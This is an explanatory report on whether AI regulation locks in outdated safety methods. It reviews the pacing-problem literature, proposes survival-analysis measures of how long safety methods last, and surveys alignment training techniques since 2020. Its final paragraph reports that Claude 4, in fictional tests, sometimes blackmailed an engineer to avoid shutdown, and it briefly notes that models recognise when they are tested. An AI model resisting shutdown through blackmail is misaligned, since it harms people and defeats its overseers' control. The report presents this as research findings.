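# How fast frontier AI safety methods are replaced, compared with how long regulation takes

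## The argument that regulation locks in outdated safety methods

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the systems developers build on them. These models write text and computer code, interpret images and carry out tasks on a computer, whereas narrower machine-learning systems do one job, such as processing insurance claims. Few companies can afford to build frontier systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the number of these companies in the United States at five to ten, and the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

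A general-purpose model learns its behaviour from examples, so its developers cannot determine what it will do by writing line-by-line instructions. They rely instead on three kinds of safety methods. Alignment methods make a model behave as its developers intend. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they preferred. Evaluation methods test what a model can or will do, using benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) or red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to expose its weaknesses. Mitigation methods, such as filters on dangerous requests and identity checks on customers, limit harm once people are using the model.

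A few governments have begun to require some of this work by law. A recurring objection is that safety methods change in months while rules take years, so a rule that names a method will hold developers to it long after they have found something better.

### Methods, and the rules that might name them

How quickly a method goes out of date depends partly on how specific its description is. Learning from human preferences is a family of methods. Direct preference optimization is a technique within that family that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without first building a separate model to score them. One company's version of the technique, with its own data and settings, is an implementation. A developer can change its implementation every few weeks, and its technique occasionally, while still using the same family of methods.

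New methods also do not always replace old ones. Leading developers replace a method when they stop relying on it because another does its job. When they layer methods, they add the new one and keep the old. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the evidence on AI risk for governments, describes layering as a way to make systems more robust when every safeguard has flaws, because if one fails, others may still prevent the harm.

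In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) distinguish several types of regulation by what they demand. Prescriptive regulation requires specific behaviour, technology or processes. Licensing, which they treat as closely related, requires a firm to get permission before it operates. Performance-based regulation specifies a result and lets the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based regulation requires a firm to assess its own risks, write a plan for handling them and follow it.

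Under one prescriptive rule in California, for example, repair shops that service car air conditioning must own refrigerant-identification equipment that meets or exceeds a specific Society of Automotive Engineers standard. A similar rule for AI might require developers to train their models with human feedback. A performance-based rule might instead cap the share of harmful requests that a model obeys, and a management-based rule might require only a risk plan. Either would leave developers free to choose their alignment method. Evaluation is a less clear case, because a regulator who caps a failure rate also needs a test to measure it, and that test can become outdated too.

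### From the pacing problem to AI

Lawyers were complaining about outdated statutes well before AI. In 1982, Guido Calabresi proposed letting judges revise them. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) made a broader complaint, called the "pacing problem", that technology was speeding up while the institutions that oversee it were slowing down. In his own chapter, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, contrasted the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing with evidence that legislatures, agencies and courts were taking longer to act.

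In one of Marchant's cases, on air pollution, the US Congress tied its requirements for meeting ozone limits to the existing ozone standard. It made no allowance for a change in that standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update it periodically. His remedies included faster rulemaking, mandatory reviews, sunset clauses (expiry dates written into a law) and rules that state principles instead of detailed prescriptions.

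Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach applied the argument to AI. In *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI*, Wallach and Marchant (2018) proposed a coordinating committee that would work mainly through soft law, meaning codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that governments cannot enforce directly. In *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, Wallach and Marchant (2019) argued that traditional regulation would produce either no rules or bad ones, because any rules rushed out for a fast-moving technology would "likely be obsolete by the time the ink dries".

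In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant reported that he and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez had compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI, and that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised. He still preferred soft law because he thought waiting for legislation was neither reasonable nor responsible. Adam Thierer, writing in The Bridge (2018), thought advocates of innovation were broadly right to see a "pacing benefit" in the gap between technology and regulation. He accepted that some technologies would need oversight and, like Marchant, looked to soft law to provide it.

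Clark and Hadfield make the version of this argument that bears most directly on safety methods. They argue that public regulation works on "a time scale that is much slower than AI progress" and that governments lack the money and the engineers to catch up. They compare the US National Science Foundation's entire spending in 2017, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Alphabet alone spent on research and development. They propose a market in regulation, in which governments would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch between them. A regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

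Under this scheme, governments would set "the goals of regulation, rather than the methods of achieving those goals". Clark and Hadfield allow that a private regulator might still dictate specific techniques, for instance to a bank that analyses customer data. But they expect competition to give that regulator a reason to keep improving its methods, a reason they think public agencies and standards committees lack.

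Ball and Ramakrishnan see a different weak point, the trigger that decides who falls under a law. Their main example is SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual calculations). In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by using more computation when responding. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and would almost certainly have stayed below the bill's threshold. They warn that a regime based on such model characteristics "may quickly become out of date", and that an agency with the power to update the trigger would find the job hard. They would prefer the law to cover companies, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, because the companies at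 the frontier change more slowly than their models do.

Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe the same mismatch. They write that the best systems become markedly more capable from one month to the next, whereas a major law "typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement". Policymakers who act early risk entrenching measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. The report calls this the "evidence dilemma".

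The contrast between technical change measured in months and regulation measured in years is now almost commonplace. It appears in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on the future of European AI governance, 81 per cent of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it within ten years. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes even faster technical change, with "monthly or even weekly iteration cycles".

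### Two meanings of ossification

People who make this argument often speak of rules "ossifying", and the word covers two separate complaints.

Procedural ossification is the claim that required procedures make rules slow and costly to issue or change. It mainly concerns notice-and-comment rulemaking, the usual US federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then publishes a final rule. McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, found that the procedure involved so much extra analysis and outside review that agencies were starting to look for ways around it.

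Two decades later, McGarity told a Senate subcommittee that matters had become worse. *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013) lists requirements that Congress, presidents and courts had added to rulemaking, including studies of the effect on small businesses, cost-benefit analyses for rules that impose more than $100 million in spending, and a duty to answer every material comment or risk losing in court. An agency that has been through this once, he said, "has every incentive to leave well enough alone". The law requires the EPA to re-examine its national air-quality standards every five years, but the agency has rarely finished a review without a lawsuit to force it. Other scholars dispute on empirical grounds how general the slowdown is, and McGarity himself limits the claim to high-stakes rules.

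The technical lock-in argument is that a rule, once in force, keeps an outdated method in use or keeps a better one out. *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) gives the fullest account of how this might happen with AI. Dickinson and Frazier argue that statutes are "sticky" because companies reorganise their business around them, and the resulting compliance work creates groups with an interest in keeping the law as it is. A mistaken rule in a large market can also spread beyond it. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and it spread flame-retardant chemicals whose health harms were understood only later. Dickinson and Frazier compare passing durable, technology-specific statutes for AI to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". They would leave most of the work to the courts and attach expiry dates and compulsory reviews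 to any statutes that legislatures do pass.

The complaints about ossified procedure and lock-in are separate, and the people who make them may want opposite things. McGarity objects that protective rules arrive too late or never; he told the senators that workers would die while the government finished a rule on silica dust. Dickinson and Frazier fear that rules will arrive too soon. An agency could spend ten years on a rule that names no method, which would be ossified procedure without lock-in, and a legislature could take only a few weeks to pass a statute that fixes a method for a generation.

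### The four premises

Put together from these strands, the argument that regulation locks in outdated safety methods has four premises:

1. Leading developers replace their safety methods quickly.
2. Governments adopt rules slowly. The adoption lag, from the start of drafting to the date on which the obligations apply, is long compared with the working life of a method.
3. Governments revise rules slowly. The revision interval, from one version of a rule to the next substantive version, is long as well.
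4. The rules name methods, and do not merely set a result to reach or a process to follow.

Suppose a rule requires the best safety technique available when it is drafted, and developers replace that technique two years later. If the rule takes three years to come into force and is revised five years after that, it will be out of date from the day it takes effect until the revision.

The argument predicts a rule that is out of date from the start and stays that way, which requires all four premises to hold. If the technique lasts ten years, the rule doesn't fall behind before its revision. Much the same is true if developers add a new technique to the old one and the rule allows the addition, since they would be using the named method anyway. If adoption takes six months, the rule starts out current and stays current for a year and a half. It then becomes outdated, but that is Dickinson and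 Frazier's worry about hasty statutes rather than Wallach and Marchant's worry about rules that are obsolete on arrival. If a revision follows after one year, the outdated version binds for only that year, provided that the drafters of the new version work faster than their predecessors did. And if the rule requires only a risk plan, the developer can change technique, amend the plan and still comply, however long the government took to write the rule.

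The evidence people offer does not cover the four equally. McGarity's concerns how rules are adopted and revised. Whether AI rules name methods at all depends on the wording of particular laws. Most statements of the argument cite how fast AI itself improves, rather than how fast developers replace safety methods. Clark and Hadfield compare regulation with "AI progress", Bengio and colleagues compare it with capabilities, and *Governing rapid technological change* reports what experts said about the pace of AI development. None of these comparisons includes a figure for how long a developer keeps an alignment technique, a test or a filter in use.

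The most common example, thresholds of training computation, has the same limitation. Ball and Ramakrishnan, Dickinson and Frazier, and Bengio and colleagues all cite thresholds that newer models have made a poor guide to risk. These thresholds determine which models or companies a law covers. An outdated threshold may cause the law to cover the wrong ones, but it does not require any developer to train, test or safeguard a model in an outdated way.

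Progress in capabilities could still indirectly make safety methods outdated sooner. Bengio and colleagues note that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once most of them score near the top, and that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Better models can therefore make an evaluation less useful. This does not show that training techniques or filters become outdated at the same rate, and Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on mitigation as "often slow to emerge".

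## How to measure whether a safety method has been replaced

Testing the premise that developers replace their safety methods quickly requires measuring how long each method stays in use. Two analysts studying the same developers could easily reach different answers, because each must first decide what counts as a single method and when it has been replaced.

### What counts as one method, and as its end

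Whether training on human preferences has been replaced depends on how specifically the method is defined. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, dates reinforcement learning from human feedback to 2017, when researchers used it for game playing and robotics. In 2020 a team applied it to text summaries and popularised proximal policy optimization, an algorithm for updating the model. Researchers later let AI models supply the feedback, and in 2023 another group introduced direct preference optimization.

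An analyst who counts families finds one method here, and developers still use it. Counting techniques gives several methods, and the analyst must check whether developers have dropped each one. Counting implementations could give hundreds, and outsiders could date very few of the changes.

A new technique may replace the old one or be used alongside it as another layer. It may also be an improved version of the old technique, in which case the method still counts as in use. Or someone may discover that the old technique never worked properly, whether or not a better one exists.

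It can be hard to tell whether a safety method has been refined or replaced. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a survey of research in the field, lists deliberative alignment as "Constitutional AI, redux". An analyst who accepts that label would record one long-lived technique instead of two separate ones.

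A method can stay in use after researchers discover a flaw in it, so its measured lifespan depends on whether the analyst ends it at the discovery or when researchers stopped using the method. Before researchers had models of human preferences, some rewarded text-writing models for using the same words as a reference text. As Gehrmann recounts, the models learned to score well with sentences that were not fluent. Researchers first patched the method, for example by adding hand-crafted rewards, and later moved to measures that compare meaning. The date of discovery matters for regulation because a rule that names a failed method is outdated even if nobody has a better one.

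A newer method is not always a substitute for an older one. Gehrmann compared a small translation-scoring model from 2022 with two much larger and newer language models on a benchmark for predicting which of two translations people preferred. The old model scored higher on translations from English into Chinese (86, against 80 and 79) but lower on translations from Chinese into English (59, against 77 and 76). Whether the newer models could replace it therefore depended on the direction of translation.

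### Where the dates could come from

The most direct source is the system card, a document that a frontier developer publishes alongside a model to describe its training, testing and safeguards. However, system cards contain only what developers choose to disclose. If a new card no longer mentions a filter, the developer may have removed it or may consider it too routine to mention. Company safety frameworks, which set out a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities, are weaker evidence. According to an update to the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such frameworks, which describe measures that developers "intend to implement" and so don't show when a developer started or stopped using them.

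Citations are easy to count, but they record what researchers discuss, which can differ from what they use. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) separated discussion from use for 62 large language models (LLMs). An automated classifier found that of 108,514 papers citing one of these models, 22,504, about a fifth, had used it in their research. The classifier missed many sentences that described use, so the true share is probably higher. Trišović also warns that a tool can become so standard that people use it without citing it. Citation counts could miss the most successful safety methods for the same reason.

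*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) shows that industry-funded papers cited increasingly recent work between 2018 and 2022, and reports a larger bias toward recent work in papers with big-tech funding. A sample of mostly company papers could therefore make methods seem to age faster than a sample of university papers would.

Benchmark scores show how well a method performs, not whether developers have adopted it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five AI agents work in parallel on the same alignment failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposes a method, trains a model with it and submits the model for scoring, and the scores appear on a shared leaderboard. The top method could change several times in two days without any developer changing how it trains its products. Benchmarks also become outdated, which makes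 old and new scores hard to compare.

Yearly surveys of alignment research come closer to a running record. In the first of a series of three, an author identified only as Gavin wrote in 2023 that the field's active research agendas had "changed completely" in five years. Gavin also complained that researchers had no common knowledge of which agendas others had abandoned or renamed.

The series shows how renaming can look like turnover. The 2023 edition has an entry for "prosaic alignment", which it describes as nudging models by optimising their output. Its examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional training and direct preference optimization. The 2024 edition gives the same examples under the name "iterative alignment", because its editors wanted a name that the people doing the work would accept. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* keeps the new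 name but splits the entry into work done during a model's initial training and work done afterwards. Someone who compared only the headings would count one agenda lost and several gained, although the family of methods is the same in all three years.

The editors acknowledge these limits on their *Methodology* page, which describes the 2025 categories as "specific to this year" and explains that they split some agendas and merged others. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, partly because the field grew and partly because the editors searched harder. They also keep a "Graveyard" of inactive agendas, which is the nearest thing in the series to a list of end dates. But companies may never have used the methods in an abandoned agenda, or may still use them after researchers have stopped writing about them. One commenter also reported that the 2025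 entry on their own group listed papers with invented titles.

Gavin's survey also predicted layering, in which the field would "throw together a dozen things", including preference training, data curation and several kinds of oversight, and hope the combination worked.

### Survival analysis and the half-life of a method

Averaging the lifespans of only the safety methods that developers have dropped underestimates how long methods last. The methods that last longest are the most likely to still be in use, so they have no end date and are left out of the average.

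Some safety methods will still be in use when a study ends, just as some patients are still alive when a medical trial ends. Medical researchers handle this with survival analysis. Applied to safety methods, it requires a start date for each method and either an end date or the date it was last seen in use. A method with no end date is *censored*, meaning that its full life is unknown but is at least as long as the observed period. The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) traces to a 1958 paper. Survival analysis has long been used outside medicine too. *From the Hands of an Early Adopter's Avatar to Virtual Junkyards* (2019) used it to study how long people keep virtual goods, and lists earlier work on open-source projects and mobile apps.

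A half-life condenses the result into one number. If *h* is the half-life in years, the share of methods still in use *t* years after adoption is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

If safety methods have a half-life of two years, half remain after two years and a quarter after four. This assumes a constant risk of replacement, so a method in its fifth year is as likely to be replaced as one in its first. *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) applies the same mathematics to AI agents. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task's length increases by a fixed amount.

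When the risk of replacement is constant, the best estimate of the half-life is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the total years of observed use, divided by the number of replacements. In the following invented example, every adoption and replacement takes place on 1 January, and observation stops on 1 January 2026.

| Invented method | Adopted | Replaced | Years of observed use |
|---|---|---|---|
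| A | 2020 | 2021 | 1 |
| B | 2021 | 2023 | 2 |
| C | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| D | 2024 | Still in use | 2 |
| E | 2022 | Still in use | 4 |
| F | 2022 | Still in use | 4 |
| G | 2021 | Still in use | 5 |
| H | 2021 | Still in use | 5 |

Dropping the five censored methods leaves three replacements in six years of use, which gives a half-life of 0.693 × 6 ÷ 3, or about 1.4 years. Including them adds 20 years of use and no replacements, which raises the half-life to 0.693 × 26 ÷ 3, or about six years. The share of methods expected to survive three years then rises from 22 per cent to 71 per cent.

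The Kaplan–Meier estimator does not assume that the risk of replacement is constant. At each replacement, it calculates the share of methods under observation that survived, then multiplies these shares together. Seven of eight methods survived the first year's replacement, six of seven the second year's and four of five the third year's, which gives an estimated survival rate of 60 per cent. Method D is included in the second year but not the third, because its third year has not yet been observed.

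The example also shows how fragile such figures are. With only three replacements, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the half-life runs from about two years to 29. Changing a definition can matter almost as much. If developers added another method to C in 2023 instead of dropping it, C has six years of use and no end date, and the half-life rises from six years to ten. If A, B, C and their successors all belong to one family, that family has not ended, and the data can give only a minimum for its life.

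A badly chosen sample can also make turnover look too slow. If the analyst starts with the methods developers use today and traces them back, the table omits A, B and C, and nothing seems to have been replaced.

### What researchers have measured so far

Librarians and bibliometricians, who study publications statistically, use the word half-life in another sense. *A Single Journal Study* (2013) adopts Burton and Kebler's definition, which is the period in which half of the currently cited literature was published. This measures the age of the references in today's papers, whereas S(t) looks forward from the day a developer adopts a method. The study put the half-life at about six years for references in a Malaysian computer science journal. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023) found that citations in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, peak soon after publication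 and then decay with a half-life of about four years. *Quantifying the Online Long-Term Interest in Research* (2022) reviews work that found a citation half-life of nearly 15 years for some topics in software engineering.

References in AI papers have also become younger. *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?* (Nguyen and Eger, 2024) examined about 300,000 papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2013 and 2022. The average age of a reference fell from 10.9 to 7.6 years in machine learning and from 10.9 to 6.15 years in NLP. In four areas of computer science outside AI, it fell by only 4 per cent on average. Nguyen and Eger attribute the drop in AI to research producing new knowledge at ever shorter intervals, which makes older knowledge go out of date sooner.

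Growth alone could produce much of this pattern. NLP submissions to the server rose about 32-fold in those nine years, doubling every 1.8 years. At that pace, about half the papers on the server are less than 1.8 years old. Authors who picked their references from it at random would produce a citation half-life of 1.8 years even if no paper ever went out of date.

The result also depends on which papers are chosen. *Citation Amnesia* (2024) reports that the average age of references in NLP fell by 12.8 per cent from its peak in 2015. Nguyen and Eger's figures imply a fall of about 28 per cent between 2015 and 2022.

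Gehrmann gives the closest figure for a safety method. In 2025, papers on reward models, the scoring models central to much preference training, cited works that were 3.6 years old on average, compared with 5.0 years for papers on evaluation metrics. Of the reward-model papers' citations, 62.2 per cent went to papers less than two years old. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that research on reward models is moving quickly. But the citation ages are poor evidence that developers are abandoning reward models, since the underlying approach dates from 2017 and many new papers on improving it would also make the references younger.

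Trišović's work is the closest to a survival study. Trišović counted how many papers used each language model per year, fitted a curve, and defined the model's lifespan as the time its use stayed above half its peak. Lifespans were 23 per cent shorter for each later year of release. If that rate held throughout, a model released in 2023 would last about a third as long as one released in 2019.

The estimates for the newest models use very little data. The study ends in 2025, so a model released in 2023 contributes only three annual counts, and the type of curve Trišović fitted can pass exactly through any three points. Trišović also excluded models whose use was still rising, and therefore describes the lifespans as lower bounds. The lack of data matters less for the overall trend, which weakened only modestly when Trišović left out the youngest models.

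A larger obstacle for safety methods is that Trišović left out techniques altogether, because scientists cite them as ideas and do not adopt them as research tools the way they adopt models. The study is a good template for the calculation, but its 23 per cent figure does not measure how long a developer keeps an alignment technique or a filter.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) instead uses the day a provider officially retires a model as the end date. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, have no retirement date in this study. An open-weight model that nearly all researchers have stopped using would therefore count as finished under Trišović's measure but not under this one.

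Other researchers have mapped topics over time. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts 150 AI topics into rising, stable and declining by their share of papers, although in a growing field a topic can lose share while gaining papers. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) counts more than 200 papers a year on preference alignment by 2025 and finds the steepest growth in safety and robustness. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) dates the growth of the safety literature from 2016, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) finds that work on value alignment began in earnest around 2015. These maps are much better at showing when a topic took off than when a method fell out of use. In a survival table built from them, most entries for a young and growing field would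 be censored, meaning that no replacement had been observed by the end of the data.

Some attempts to measure regulatory lag time how long the law takes to follow a new AI capability, which is different from how long a safety method lasts before it is replaced. They count from the developer's first demonstration of the capability to the date a binding rule takes effect. Countries without a rule are censored, meaning that only a minimum lag is known for them. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so by this measure the first official response came before the capability. A broad law can also cover several capabilities from the same day, which makes governments appear to have responded fastest to the newest one.

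### What a direct measurement would need

We found no study that directly measures how long leading developers keep a safety method in use. System cards and other technical documents contain the raw material, but someone would have to compile it into a dataset using consistent rules.

Each row of the table would be one method at one developer, because companies can drop the same technique years apart. The rules would set in advance how finely to distinguish methods, and would count a renamed method as new only if its procedure had changed. The table would have to include both well-known methods and those that developers tried briefly and dropped.

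The start date should be the first documented use in a released model. Publication dates are a poor substitute because a technique may be adopted years after publication, or never. Recent papers can also describe old practice. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 records, warns that a new paper may evaluate a model family that is already several generations behind.

End dates would be harder to establish. If a developer's March system card mentions a method and its September card does not, the developer may have stopped using the method in between, or may only have stopped describing it. The dataset would need a separate code for these omissions, and the analyst would have to calculate the half-life twice, once counting them as end dates and once assuming the method is still in use. Where a developer confirms that it stopped using a method, the dataset would also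 record whether another method replaced it, the method failed, or the developer no longer needed it.

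## How alignment training methods have changed since 2020

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. Developers then adjust how it responds to people during post-training, where most alignment work happens. Since 2020, they have changed who judges a model's answers and by what standard. More recently, some have also begun to shape a model's behaviour before post-training.

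### Learning from human comparisons

In 2020, the usual way to teach a model to summarise was to have it imitate summaries that people had written. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI on people's judgements instead. They showed contractors pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, asked which was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. From the answers they trained a reward model, which gives any summary a score. For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

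−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts the gap between two scores into a probability. The quantity falls as the reward model scores the preferred summary further above the other one.

Stiennon and colleagues then used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the summarising model to earn higher scores. A model trained only to raise its score can drift into kinds of text that were missing from the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores inaccurately. They therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model moved away from its starting version, which had been trained only to imitate human summaries.

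A model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) was trained on comparisons, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 per cent. Part of the advantage came from length, as the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and correcting for this lowered their score by about five percentage points.

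*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the procedure from one task to almost anything a user might ask. OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, its general-purpose model, and called the result InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked its outputs to train a reward model, which needed only about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then used PPO to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

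The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. The same contractors had supplied the training preferences, which could have biased the result towards InstructGPT, but others who had supplied none preferred it at about the same rate. Training also made the model worse on some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this loss by mixing pretraining text into the training, which changed their implementation but not the technique.

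The InstructGPT paper shows that OpenAI had applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to a leading model by March 2022. It does not show when customers first received a model trained this way, because the InstructGPT models they were using when OpenAI collected prompts for the paper had learned only from written examples.

### Written principles in place of human judgements of harm

A developer that relies on human comparisons has to collect new ones whenever it changes its criteria for a good answer. To shorten that cycle, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) replaced human labels with a model's for one task, judging whether an answer is harmful. They wrote 16 principles to guide the model.

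The method has two stages. In the first, a model trained to be helpful, but not to be harmless, answers a prompt designed to elicit a harmful response. The researchers ask it to criticise its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. They repeat this up to four times, then train a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes pairs of answers, and another model picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and use it for reinforcement learning as before.

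Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from the AI system with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons from people. They wrote that the method "partially replaces" reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this report's terms, they replaced the human labels for harmlessness and layered the result on the existing technique.

Crowd workers who chatted with the models rated those trained on AI feedback as significantly less harmful than those trained on human labels of harm, with little loss of helpfulness. The older models often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions, whereas the new ones explained their objections. However, the test instructions favoured the new method. When Anthropic collected the older labels, it asked workers simply to choose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion. For the new test, it told workers to prefer an explanation to an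 evasion when both were equally harmless. Some of the gain may therefore come from the changed instructions.

Anthropic used Constitutional AI to train its first Claude models, released in 2023. In 2024, it added a principle for Claude 3 to encourage respect for disability rights. A developer that trains this way can change what its model learns by editing a written principle, without changing the technique.

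### Preference training without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a separate reward model, and the model being trained has to keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) at Stanford returned to human comparisons and showed that developers could skip both steps.

Their argument starts from the aim that Stiennon's team had already set, a high score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Mathematicians can write down the exact solution to that problem. The ideal model takes the probability that the starting model gave each answer, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging the equation gives the score in terms of the ideal model:

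score = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀ is the same probability in the starting model. The last term is very expensive to compute. But the loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

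loss = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) )

averaged over all the comparisons, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Before training, the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The loss then falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update.

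Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from the 2020 work, using a model with six billion parameters. They had GPT-4 compare summaries from DPO and PPO with human-written ones. It preferred DPO's about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 made the same comparison, it chose DPO's 54 per cent of the time if the prompt included concision as a criterion alongside quality, but only 47 per cent if it did not.

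For dialogue, the researchers used a different baseline because they could not get a publicly available PPO-trained model to outperform the base model it was trained from. The experiments showed that a simpler procedure could match PPO on small models, but not whether it would do so on frontier models.

*InstructionCP* (2024) lists two variants of direct preference optimization that appeared within about a year of the original. Identity policy optimization drops the assumption that a hidden score explains people's choices, and Kahneman–Tversky optimization needs only a judgment of whether a single answer is desirable. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still describes the original method as simpler to implement and more stable to train than reinforcement learning.

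Meta used DPO in training Llama 3, an open-weight model family it released in 2024. The accounts of alignment training that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 do not mention DPO. A count of papers would show rapid turnover in this branch of research, but all of these techniques learn from people's judgements of answers.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Constitutional AI uses written principles to shape the training data, and the finished model can answer without referring to them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to reason through written policies before it answers.

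*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a method in which researchers label each prompt with a safety category and give a reasoning model both the prompt and the policies for that category. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and the researchers train a model to reproduce both. In OpenAI's version, the same model acts as teacher and student, whereas several later teams used a strong model to teach a weaker one. After this training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning with a judge model that could read the policies.

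OpenAI used the technique on its reasoning models beginning with o1, which it first released in September 2024, about three months before the paper. DPO was published roughly a year before Llama 3 used it. A method's publication date can therefore be earlier or later than the date it comes into use.

Researchers still work on training models against written standards. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines the problem in terms of a developer's written specifications, a model that produces reasoning and then an answer, and a function that returns 1 if the answer complies with the specifications and 0 if it does not. The definition draws on Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment and fits both, so on this view they belong to the same family of techniques.

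In August 2025, OpenAI shifted the focus of its safety training from the user's request to the model's answer. Earlier training had taught its models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse, which works badly for questions that a student and an attacker might both ask. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalizes unsafe content in proportion to its severity and favors helpful answers, even those that help only indirectly by suggesting a safer alternative. The model still learns to reason over written policies before it is trained with this reward.

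OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5 and compared it with o3, which it had trained to refuse harmful requests. GPT-5 answered dual-use questions more safely, its mistakes were less serious, and it was more helpful. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but controlled experiments gave similar results.

Refusal training is still used. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses safe completion as the main measure for harmful requests, but also reports how often the model refuses when attackers try to trick it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

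### Training models that act on their own

When Anthropic trained Claude 4, released in May 2025, the vast majority of its training data for helpful and harmless behaviour still came from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat conversations. In fictional tests, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the chat data, which contained no examples of a model using tools, although people increasingly used Claude as an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

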